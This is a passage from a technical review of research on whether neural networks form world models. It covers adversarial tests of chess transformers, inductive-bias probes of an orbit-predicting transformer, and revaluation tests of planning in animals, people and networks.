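| 2 million | 99.1% | 40.8% | 85.4% | 84.1% | 77.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 99.86% | 17.2% | 67.3% | 51.6% | 54.1% | 97.2% |

More training data helped against most opponents but hardly at all against the strongest. Games between that opponent and the model trained on 10 million games lasted about 52 moves after the opening, and the model made about half of those moves. At the model's ordinary error rate, only about 4 percent of these games would have contained an error.

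The 97.2 percent includes games in which the model made an illegal move (44.5 percent of games) and games in which it wrongly predicted that the game was over (50.2 percent). Ending a game early also breaks the rules, but it suggests trouble recognizing checkmates and draws more than trouble finding a legal move. Illegal moves alone still occurred at more than ten times the rate expected from the test games.

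Unfamiliar moves can't easily explain these failures, because any legal sequence could have appeared in the random training games. The unlikely-move opponent caused no more failures than random play did against this model, so passing a test with adversarial detours is only weak evidence of soundness. The synthetic Othello model still looks sounder than this chess model, which failed more than half of its games against a similar opponent. But Vafa and colleagues didn't test the Othello model against an opponent that tries to elicit illegal replies.

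The Lichess model trained on all the legal moves made legal moves 99.98 percent of the time on test games, but the random opponent succeeded against it in 91 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the next-token Lichess model. Game length explains most of this difference. A model that gives equal probability to good and bad moves doesn't play to win, and its games lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening, compared with 50 for the next-token model. No training game exceeded 150 moves, and the models became extremely unreliable beyond that point. Illegal moves and wrong endings account for only 17 of the 91 percentage points. Most of the remaining failures were probably outputs that weren't properly written moves.

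Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden breakdown after 150 moves as evidence that the models don't use an abstract board. That conclusion is too strong, because these transformers learn a separate code for each position in the sequence and weren't trained on the later codes. They also trained 24 models with the LLaMA design, which encodes sequence position differently, and some of these could predict legal moves beyond move 150. But the LLaMA models were even less sound overall, and most of their errors came before move 150. The illegal-reply opponent succeeded in 97.9 percent of games against the next-token version trained on 10 million random games.

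### Why the Lichess model looked sounder

The next-token Lichess model did much better than the one trained on 10 million random games. The illegal-reply opponent succeeded against the Lichess model in only about 39 percent of games, although both models made legal moves at almost the same rate on test games. Their datasets were also similar in size, at 2.3 billion and 2.0 billion tokens, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

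Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the Lichess model stays close to familiar games because it predicts moves that are good as well as legal, and so puts most of its probability on a few moves. A model of random games spreads its probability over all the legal moves, so a fairly small error can make an illegal move its top choice. The Lichess model also had fewer chances to fail against the random opponent. Its games were less than half as long as the random-game model's, probably because it often won by checkmate.

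To test their explanation, the researchers began games with random legal moves that did not appear together in the training set. The table shows how often each opponent then succeeded against the next-token Lichess model:

| Opponent | 10 familiar moves | 20 unfamiliar moves | 40 unfamiliar moves | 60 unfamiliar moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
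| Unlikely move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Board error | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model doesn't capture the game's abstract rules. The results show that its apparent soundness depended on familiar openings. But against every opponent except the cooperative one, it failed less often after 60 unfamiliar moves than the model trained on 10 million random games did after familiar moves.

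Karvonen's skill estimate may explain part of the increase. If random openings make a model predict the moves of weak players, it should spread its probability over more moves and take longer to win, both of which would give an opponent more chances. Adding the high-skill direction during these games would show how much this effect contributes.

The cooperative opponent's results look different because of how the human games ended. After familiar openings, about 21 of its 28.7 percentage points came from wrongly predicted endings and only 3 from illegal moves. About 70 percent of the Lichess games ended early, usually after a blunder, because a player resigned, agreed to a draw or ran out of time. The test counts an end marker in such a position as a rule violation, but it may be a good prediction of what people do.

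### Does the decoded board affect the moves?

If the model chose its moves using the board that the probe reads, corrupting that board should have led to illegal moves. The board-error opponent made the probe much less accurate, but it caused fewer failures than random play against the models in both tables. Training the probe together with the model didn't help. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 to almost 100 percent of squares, yet the illegal-reply opponent still succeeded in 97.6 percent of games.

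Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether errors in the decoded board could explain the illegal moves made against the board-error opponent. A move caused by such an error should be legal on the decoded board. For models trained on the three largest datasets, only 2 to 19 percent of the illegal moves were legal on that board. (The paper's text describes these figures the opposite way from the table's caption, but only the caption fits the paper's conclusion.) For models trained on 500,000 games, 26 to 58 percent were, so a wrong board may explain many of their mistakes.

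The last piece of evidence comes from gradients, which give the direction in which a small change in the activations would increase an error fastest. Balogh and Jelasity compared the gradient for the model's next-token error with the gradient for the probe's board error. The two were almost perpendicular, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means exactly perpendicular. The researchers infer that move prediction and the probe rely on separate parts of the last layer's activations.

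This evidence is weak for the next-token models because their gradient depends on which legal move the player happened to choose, and the board position doesn't determine that choice. The models trained on all legal moves don't have this problem, but their gradients were almost perpendicular too.

The larger problem is that the probes read only the last layer. After that layer, the network computes only a weighted sum of the activations for each possible token. A weighted sum of what is on each square can't determine the legal moves, because a move such as a bishop's requires every square on its path to be empty. A network that uses an internal board must therefore use it in earlier layers, and a board found in the last layer may no longer affect the network's moves.

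Karvonen's results fit this explanation. He deleted pieces from the 8-layer model's internal board by editing a single layer. When he edited layer 5, 85.5 percent of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5 percent when he edited the last layer and 41 percent with no edit. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers that learn several versions of Othello, similarly describes an edit at the last layer as a late change to the output that can't redirect the earlier computation.

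The chess results show that an accurate board in the last layer doesn't guarantee legal play. They don't contradict the successful board edits in Othello, which changed earlier layers. The failure of joint training is more informative than the gradients, because training a last-layer probe jointly with the model also changes the earlier layers that feed into the last one. Repeating the board-error attack with a probe on a middle layer would be a fairer test of whether these models use an internal board.

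### New positions and chess variants

The types of illegal moves don't show whether the models tracked the board incorrectly or misapplied the rules. Moving a piece from an empty square would suggest a board-tracking error. More often, the models tried to move a piece that was blocked or could not leave its square, or they broke a more complicated rule. Models trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves. A king move is legal only if no enemy piece attacks the new square, so an illegal one could come from misplacing an enemy piece or from misapplying the rule.

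Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed the tracking problem by giving the model the current position instead of the list of moves. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move in more than 500 million positions. They left out positions that can arise only after a pawn's promotion, such as those where one side has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same color. They then tested it on these and other unfamiliar positions:

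| Position | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-color bishops | 99.6% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks on one side | 90.2% |

The four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles all involved pinned pieces, which can't move because that would expose their own king. The board contained a pinned piece in 342 cases, so the model usually respected this rule too.

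Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row and leaves the pawns in their usual places. The model's score of 96.5 percent on the starting positions is weak evidence, because every pawn can legally advance at the start, wherever the other pieces are, so a model that always moved a pawn would score 100 percent. Complete Chess960 games provide much better evidence, and there the model made legal moves 99.4 percent of the time. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it made legal moves 96 percent of the time.

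The model's strategy adapted less well than its grasp of the rules. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde it finished last against a version of Stockfish made for chess variants. Its Lichess rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550), perhaps because the shuffled start also keeps human opponents from using memorized openings.

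These results are good evidence that a transformer can apply the rules of chess to kinds of positions it wasn't trained on. They also make it more plausible that errors in tracking the board cause many of the failures in models that read only moves, as errors in tracking the taxi's position did in the Manhattan model. But the models differ in size and training data, and Mészáros and colleagues didn't use an opponent that searches for mistakes. Their model isn't sound either, since at 99.4 percent legal moves, more than one in five Chess960 games would contain an illegal move if the model made 40 moves in each.

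Tests of general language models gave a less favorable result. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that illegal moves became more common and move quality fell steeply as positions became less like those probably in the models' training data. It concludes that current language models rely on familiar patterns and lack a robust representation of chess. This result and that of Mészáros and colleagues could both be right, because they trained their model specifically on hundreds of millions of chess positions, and general language models don't get that training.

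## A model of planetary orbits retrained on new questions

The tests so far looked at how well models perform the task they learned in training, such as giving directions or choosing legal moves. But someone who knows what is on an Othello board can also answer other questions about it, such as which player has more discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this idea. They train an existing model further on a few examples of a new question whose answer depends only on the true state, then check whether it generalizes as a learner that knew the state would. In their main experiment, a transformer that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly did badly when retrained to predict the force of gravity on them.

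The test is called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to choose when several fit the data. Despite its name, the probe is a behavioral test, because it uses only the model's outputs after the extra training, not its activations.

### Two scores for how a model generalizes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task. In the simplest version of the test, the experimenters give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on a few labeled inputs and record its answers for other inputs. Then they repeat the process with new labels and a fresh copy. The examples often don't determine the right answers for other inputs, so the scores measure consistency rather than accuracy.

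If m_D(x) is the model's answer to input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two scores are:

- R-IB (respecting state) = the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state
- D-IB (distinguishing state) = 1 minus the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when x and x′ lead to different states

They resemble the compression and distinction scores for automata, but they apply to what a model learns next.

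In the two-column dropping game, the histories 12 and 21 both lead to the board (1, 1), while 112 and 121 both lead to (2, 1). Suppose each dataset reveals the labels of 12 and 121. A learner that tracks the board gives 21 the same label as 12, and 112 the same label as 121. A learner that looks only at the last move instead gives 112 the label of 12, and 21 the label of 121. Averaged over the four possible labelings, the scores are:

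| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the board | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the last move | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Even a perfect learner has a D-IB of only 0.5, because two different boards get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The last two columns use the simplest such rescaling. Random guessing gets a perfect D-IB, so a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is high too.

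Orbits need a more general version, because two planets almost never have exactly the same state and the answers are numbers. For this, the researchers compare the model with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as its input. For each pair of inputs, they measure how well the model's answer to one predicts its answer to the other across many datasets:

Î(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))]

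Here ℓ measures the error, and h is any permitted way of converting one answer into the other. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the answer unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so Î is the negative of the average squared difference between the two answers. The researchers group the pairs by the oracle's value of Î and plot the model's average for each group. A model that generalizes like the oracle would produce a 45-degree line.

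### Accurate orbits and inaccurate forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each training sequence listed the coordinates of these bodies at intervals of either a week or six months, with each coordinate assigned to one of 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

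In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The researchers created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with answers that were linear functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each dataset. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

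They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict a quantity with a physical meaning, the force between planet and star. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The fine-tuning data covered the planets of our solar system, with the true force given at 1 percent of the points, and the transformer's predictions for the other points were poor. An oracle that looked up the most similar known states predicted the forces well from equally sparse data.

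For a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data, on five samples of its predictions for other systems. The search found a different formula for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on neither the star nor the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

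The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are not good evidence that it switches between laws. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and if its predictions follow no simple formula, a search for one will return a different bad approximation for each sample.

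The larger test also gave the oracle an advantage. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the transformer could hardly infer m₁ from the positions, while the oracle received it directly. The researchers revealed the force at two points of each test orbit, but the transformer would have had to memorize the mass implied by the force at those points for each planet.

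This can't explain all the failures. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose mass ratio can be inferred from their movements. This transformer still did poorly on the inductive bias probe, and the search on its force predictions found F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

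A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that those values were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

### Walks along a line and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested five network designs on two environments with finitely many states. In one, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. The other is Othello, with 20 million training games. The designs were the transformer, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2). The four recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and carry a running summary forward.

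On the line with five positions, every trained model's top prediction was legal. On Othello it was legal at least 99.2 percent of the time. The table shows how training on these sequences changed the two scores, compared with fine-tuning the same network from random weights:

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
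| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

Training improved the scores on the line, but they fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer consistently did worse than the other designs. Training the Othello transformer left its R-IB unchanged and substantially lowered its D-IB. By these scores, learning to predict 20 million games of Othello made it no better at learning new facts about the board.

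This is hard to reconcile with the earlier Othello experiments, in which editing a similar transformer's internal representation of the board changed its moves as predicted. One possible explanation is that the test penalizes a sensible way to generalize. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc. The test gives those boards unrelated random labels, so similar answers lower D-IB even if the network represents both boards perfectly.

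That doesn't explain the low R-IB, because two histories that lead to the same board should get the same answer whatever the labels are. As the researchers raised the number of labeled examples from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853, but its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. This suggests that it increasingly memorized individual histories, and is good evidence that fine-tuning didn't make it rely on the board alone.

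The choice of test inputs may help explain the untrained transformer's high scores. The inputs were the opening moves of 210 games that all used the same ten moves in different orders. A network that ignored the order could distinguish many of the positions just by which squares had discs. The untrained network may therefore be a stronger baseline here than its lack of training suggests.

### Boards with the same legal moves

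Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group states by their legal next moves. On a line with five positions, for example, the three inner positions permit the same moves, so distinguishing them would do little to help a model that only predicts the next token. Beckmann and colleagues later found a similar grouping in the taxi model's codes for intersections.

To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. All five designs had a higher D-IB when the legal moves differed, in both environments.

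They also fine-tuned a Mamba model to output the whole Othello board. Even when the model got some discs wrong, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one.

The grouping seems real, but it explains very little of the low Othello scores. The transformer's D-IB was 0.624 over all pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves must therefore be rare, around 1 percent of the total, and barely affect the average. Most pairs of boards that the transformer fails to distinguish have different legal moves. The explanation works better on the line, where the LSTM and both Mamba models scored above 0.9 for positions with different legal moves.

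Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common than other boards do, so some of the gap could come from their general similarity and not from their legal moves. Comparing pairs of boards that differ by the same number of discs would help separate the two explanations.

### Do the scores predict performance on new tasks?

The scores would matter more if they predicted how well models learn useful tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned each Othello model to judge which color has more discs, which half of the board has more black discs, and whether black has more discs along the edges. They report that models with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks.

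Their own figures don't support this. They combined the scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported correlations with performance between 0.46 and 0.97, but left out the signs. The published tables imply that the correlations were negative, so a higher ratio went with worse performance. The untrained RNN strongly influences this result because its nearly random answers give it a D-IB of 0.990 and by far the highest ratio, but the correlations with accuracy remain negative without it. R-IB alone correlates positively with performance, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8 across the ten models.

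Training on Othello games clearly helped on all three tasks. The trained transformer judged which color has more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained one. Yet the untrained transformer had the better D-IB and about the same R-IB. So poor scores on the inductive bias probe don't mean that a model has learned nothing useful about the board. A model can do well on the new tasks, which have simple answers based on counting discs, and still do badly on the probe, which uses arbitrary labels.

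A different measure provides better evidence of a link between world models and later learning. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's cubes. The more accurately an ordinary probe could read the cube's state from a model's activations, the more the model improved in later reinforcement learning.

### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

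Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a failure afterwards has two possible explanations. The original network may have lacked the relevant structure, or it may have had the structure and gradient descent damaged it while fitting the few examples in some easier way.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for the second explanation. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe to read the force from the transformer's activations without changing its weights. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned transformer. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned transformer predicted a force pointing away from the Sun.

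They found that fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers, making a planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from them. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every planet orbited a star of the same mass. This is a reasonable objection to the test on our solar system, but not to the larger test that produced the five strange formulas, which included stars of many different masses.

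Their comparison also seems uneven. They list 10,000 orbits for training the probe, while the fine-tuned model learned from a few labeled points in a single solar system. Some of the difference between 0.91 and 0.05 may therefore come from the data rather than the method.

Fine-tuning can make information easier to read from a model. *RigidBench* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of a video model raised the R² of a linear probe for position from 0.709 to 0.785. A fine-tuned model can also succeed where the original failed. In a supernova simulation, Internò and colleagues could read almost nothing about the star's energy from models that predicted the explosion badly, but a fully fine-tuned model predicted the energy with an average error of 18 percent.

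For these reasons, fine-tuning results are poor evidence about what the original network contained unless there is a suitable control. One such control would be a transformer already known to use the Newtonian state. If it also failed after fine-tuning, the test would be at fault. The oracle is not a suitable control because it is a different kind of learner that starts with the true state. Vafa judges foundation models by how they behave on new tasks, and by that standard a model that loses its physics during fine-tuning still has a practical problem.

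The linear probe doesn't establish that the transformer knew Newton's law either. When the time steps are short, a planet's acceleration is nearly proportional to

next position − 2 × current position + previous position.

The force is the acceleration multiplied by the planet's mass. A network that predicts the next position accurately will therefore contain most of what a linear probe needs to calculate the force, however it makes the prediction. Internò and colleagues themselves derive a similar result, a bound under which accurate prediction makes many physical quantities readable by a linear probe.

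They also searched for a formula that fits their probe's output, and they say the result recovers the inverse-square law. The formula they selected contains a 1/r² term, but also a large sine term that they treat as noise. Under the simplest formula from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gravity grows stronger with distance.

They also did not edit the activations to check whether the transformer uses the force to predict positions. A failed probe would not have answered that question either, because a model's forecasts can depend on a quantity that no linear probe can read (*What Can Latent World Models Know?*, 2026).

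### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Predicting these orbits doesn't require forces. Johannes Kepler showed in the early 1600s that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, decades before Isaac Newton explained why. A network could infer the ellipse from earlier positions and predict later positions along it. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and left out the planets' pull on each other.

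The researchers chose planetary orbits because of the history of Kepler's and Newton's models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that both models worked very well on one task, but Newton's also applied to other problems. They wanted to know whether AI models had made the same leap so far, not whether they ever could.

But a model that has only reached Kepler's stage may still have a world model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Kepler's ellipse as an advance in understanding over tables of observed positions, because the ellipse is a compact model that accounts for those positions. The orbit experiment is therefore evidence that the transformer lacked a Newtonian world model, but it doesn't rule out a different one.

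The test's result also depends on the choice of "true" state. Vafa and colleagues say that their method gives the same result for equivalent representations of the state, because it depends only on whether two states are the same. This is right for finite environments with random labels, but in the orbit test the answers were linear functions of Newton's variables. Kepler's variables (the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the orbital period) contain nearly the same information, but the answers are complicated functions of them. A network that generalized smoothly in Kepler's variables would do badly on the test even if it described every orbit perfectly.

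Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the transformer hadn't learned Newton's law and which changes to its design would help. They examined the released model's initial codes for the 7,000 coordinate bins. These codes start out random, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. A linear probe recovered each bin's coordinate from its code with an R² of only about 0.86.

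The network's predictions are almost perfect despite this poor spatial map, so its later layers must handle positions much more accurately than the initial codes suggest. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the map a "deal breaker" because calculating the force requires accurate distances. But the bins do make learning harder. In smaller experiments on simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

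An alternative to binning the coordinates is to give them to the network as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors accumulate when such a model predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes part of its next input. When they added random noise to the inputs during training, the model learned to tolerate these errors and predicted orbits better than models that used bins.

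Continuous coordinates alone did not produce a Newtonian model. What mattered most was how many past positions the network could see. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simulated ellipses and used linear probes to look for each kind of model:

| Positions visible | R² for Newton's forces | R² for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
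| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformers that saw more positions predicted more accurately, so there is no reason to expect better prediction alone to move a network from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces. The 100-position model also shows that a probe can read forces fairly well from a network that seems to work mainly with ellipses, which further weakens the argument of Internò and colleagues.

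The two-position result is less impressive as a discovery of Newton's law. With only two positions, the model can't easily fit an ellipse and needs the acceleration to find the next position. Every star in this dataset also had the same mass. In the original data the star's mass varied, and two positions are not enough to determine it, so a network restricted to two positions would lack information it needs.

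Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activations or repeat the fine-tuning test, although their two-position transformer would be a natural candidate for the missing control. They speculate that a Newtonian model would handle situations unlike its training data better than a Keplerian one, but don't test this. One test would be to push the planet onto a new orbit halfway through a sequence. A model that used the last two positions to calculate the force should soon predict the new orbit correctly, while a model that fitted one ellipse to all the earlier positions should keep making errors.

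## Agents whose goal is changed after training

The orbit experiments left open whether the transformer never learned Newton's law or lost it during fine-tuning. Psychologists who study animals avoid this problem by changing only what the animal wants or where to find it, then recording its choices before it can learn the new answer by trial and error. An animal that knows how its maze or levers work can change its choices at once. Researchers call this a revaluation test and now also use it on people and trained networks.

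### Latent learning and devaluation

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with many junctions. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. The third group made many errors for ten days, but soon after the food appeared it did as well as the first group. These rats had evidently learned the layout without a food reward, which psychologists call latent learning. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a related result. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went quickly to the right place when they were later hungry or thirsty.

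In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson changed the value of a food that rats had learned to work for. The rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made the rats ill after eating one of the two foods, and later let them press the lever again without delivering anything. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the food the lever used to deliver. They couldn't have learned this from the results of pressing, so they must have known which food the lever gave. Animals don't always act on this knowledge. Akam, Costa and Dayan point out in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that animals can become insensitive to devaluation with enough training and keep pressing.

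### Three ways to value a choice

A model-free learner stores one number for each state or action, its estimate of the reward to come. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it updates the number for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, and γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The stored numbers, called cached values, record how good a state has been but not why, so new information about a distant reward changes the value of s only when the learner passes through s again.

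A model-based learner has a world model by design and stores transitions and rewards separately. To choose an action, it plans by working out where each one would lead and adding up the rewards along the way.

The successor representation lies between these two. For every pair of states, it stores M(s, s′), the number of future visits to s′ that the learner expects after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

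V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where R(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum runs over all states. The learner knows where each state leads in the long run, but it stores this as a finished prediction and doesn't work it out again from the individual steps.

### Swapping the rewards, then the links

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used two kinds of change that together distinguish the three learners. Suppose state 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which gives a reward of 10, while state 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which gives a reward of 1. With γ = 1, all three learners value state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1, so they prefer to start from state 1.

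In reward revaluation, the experimenter swaps the two rewards, so that 5 pays 1 and 6 pays 10. The learner finds this out by starting from 3 and from 4, never from 1 or 2. In transition revaluation, the rewards keep their original places, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. Again the learner starts only from 3 and 4. It then has to choose between 1 and 2, and in both cases the right choice is now 2:

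| Learner | Values of 1 and 2 after swapped rewards | Values of 1 and 2 after swapped links |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 and 1 (fails) | 10 and 1 (fails) |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (passes) | 10 and 1 (fails) |
| Planning | 1 and 10 (passes) | 1 and 10 (passes) |

The learner with cached values updates those of states 3 and 4 but not those of 1 and 2, because it hasn't returned to 1 and 2. The learner with a successor representation still predicts that 1 leads to 5. This prediction is correct after the rewards swap, when the learner only has to multiply it by the new reward, but it is out of date after the links swap. The planner then gets the right answer by combining the old step from 1 to 3 with the new step from 3 to 6.

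People adjusted after both changes, but less reliably after the links were swapped. A pure successor representation would have failed that test completely, and a perfect planner would have done equally well on both. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people rely partly on a successor representation.

The difference could also come from a planner that learns links more slowly than rewards. Suppose one visit moves its estimates of rewards 90 percent of the way to the new value, but its estimates of links only 30 percent. After one visit to each changed reward, it values state 1 at 1.9 and state 2 at 9.1, so it switches to state 2. After one visit to each changed link, it values them at 7.3 and 3.7, so it still prefers state 1. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a planner with these two learning rates among its simulated alternatives.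 Giving people more practice with the new links would help separate the explanations, because the slow planner would eventually correct its value for state 1, but a successor representation that never revisits that state would not.

A learner can also pass both tests without planning when it chooses. If it remembers that state 1 led to state 3, it can replay that memory after the value of state 3 has fallen to 1. The ordinary update for cached values then lowers the value of state 1 too. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that replay updates the successor representation in a similar way. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested 24 people on a reward revaluation task and argues that replay between the stages helps them adjust.

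An agent that passes must therefore have kept the link from 1 to 3 somewhere and used it between the change and the choice. That link is a modest world model, but it may not be in the network. Many reinforcement-learning agents store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so the link may exist only in the stored experience. An experimenter can check this by deleting that experience before the change.

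The successor representation also weakens the usual interpretation of Tolman and Honzik's result. Their rats found a new reward in an unchanged maze, so stored predictions of where each corridor led would have been enough to reach it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning with such predictions.

### The two-step task and its imitators

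The two-step task, which psychologists have used widely with people, gives an informative choice on almost every trial, whereas a revaluation test gives only one for each change. The player first chooses A or B. A leads to state a 70 percent of the time and to state b otherwise, while B does the reverse. Each state then offers two options, whose chances of giving a reward drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent.

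Trials are most informative when a player chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition and wins. A cached-value learner raises its value for A and tends to repeat it. A planner raises its value for b and tends to switch to B, which usually leads to b. For example, if a planner valued both states at 0.5 and the win raised its value for b to 0.6, it would value A at 0.53 and B at 0.57. A successor representation favors the same switch, because the links haven't changed.

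People who show more of the planner's pattern also seem to be more sensitive to devaluation. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* combined the two tests in an experiment with 95 participants, who earned gold coins in one state and silver coins in the other. After one kind of coin lost its value, participants who had shown more of the planner's pattern were less likely to keep choosing the action that led to that coin.

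In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues reported the same pattern in a recurrent network. They trained it with a model-free method over many rounds of the task, then fixed its weights so it could adapt to new rewards only through its internal activity. The network still switched its choice after a rare transition led to a win. They took this to show that model-free training can produce a network that behaves like a model-based learner.

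Three years earlier, Akam and colleagues had shown that much simpler strategies also produce the pattern. They simulated a version of the task with common transitions on 80 percent of trials and no choice at the second step. One state gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swapped between blocks of trials.

The "reward-as-cue" agent treats the last trial as a signal for the next choice. It chooses A after a win in state a or a loss in state b, and B after a win in state b or a loss in state a. An ordinary model-free method can learn these four responses, and the agent never needs to change them when the blocks change. Like the planner, it switches actions after a rare transition and a win, but it does so without predicting where either action leads. When a is the better state, the agent picks A 80 percent of the time and wins about 61 percent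 of trials. Always picking A would win 68 percent.

The "latent-state" agent does better. It continually estimates the probability that a is currently the better state, and chooses A when that probability is high. Winning in state a multiplies the odds by four, because a win there is four times as likely when a is the better state. This agent won about as often as the planner and behaved so similarly that Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting both models to the full record of choices. The reward-as-cue agent was easier to detect, because only the most recent trial affected its choices.

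Of these two imitators, the reward-as-cue agent has only a table of responses. The latent-state agent has a world model of one part of the task, because it represents a hidden fact about its environment and expects that fact to change occasionally. But it lacks a model of what its own actions do, which is what the two-step pattern is supposed to reveal.

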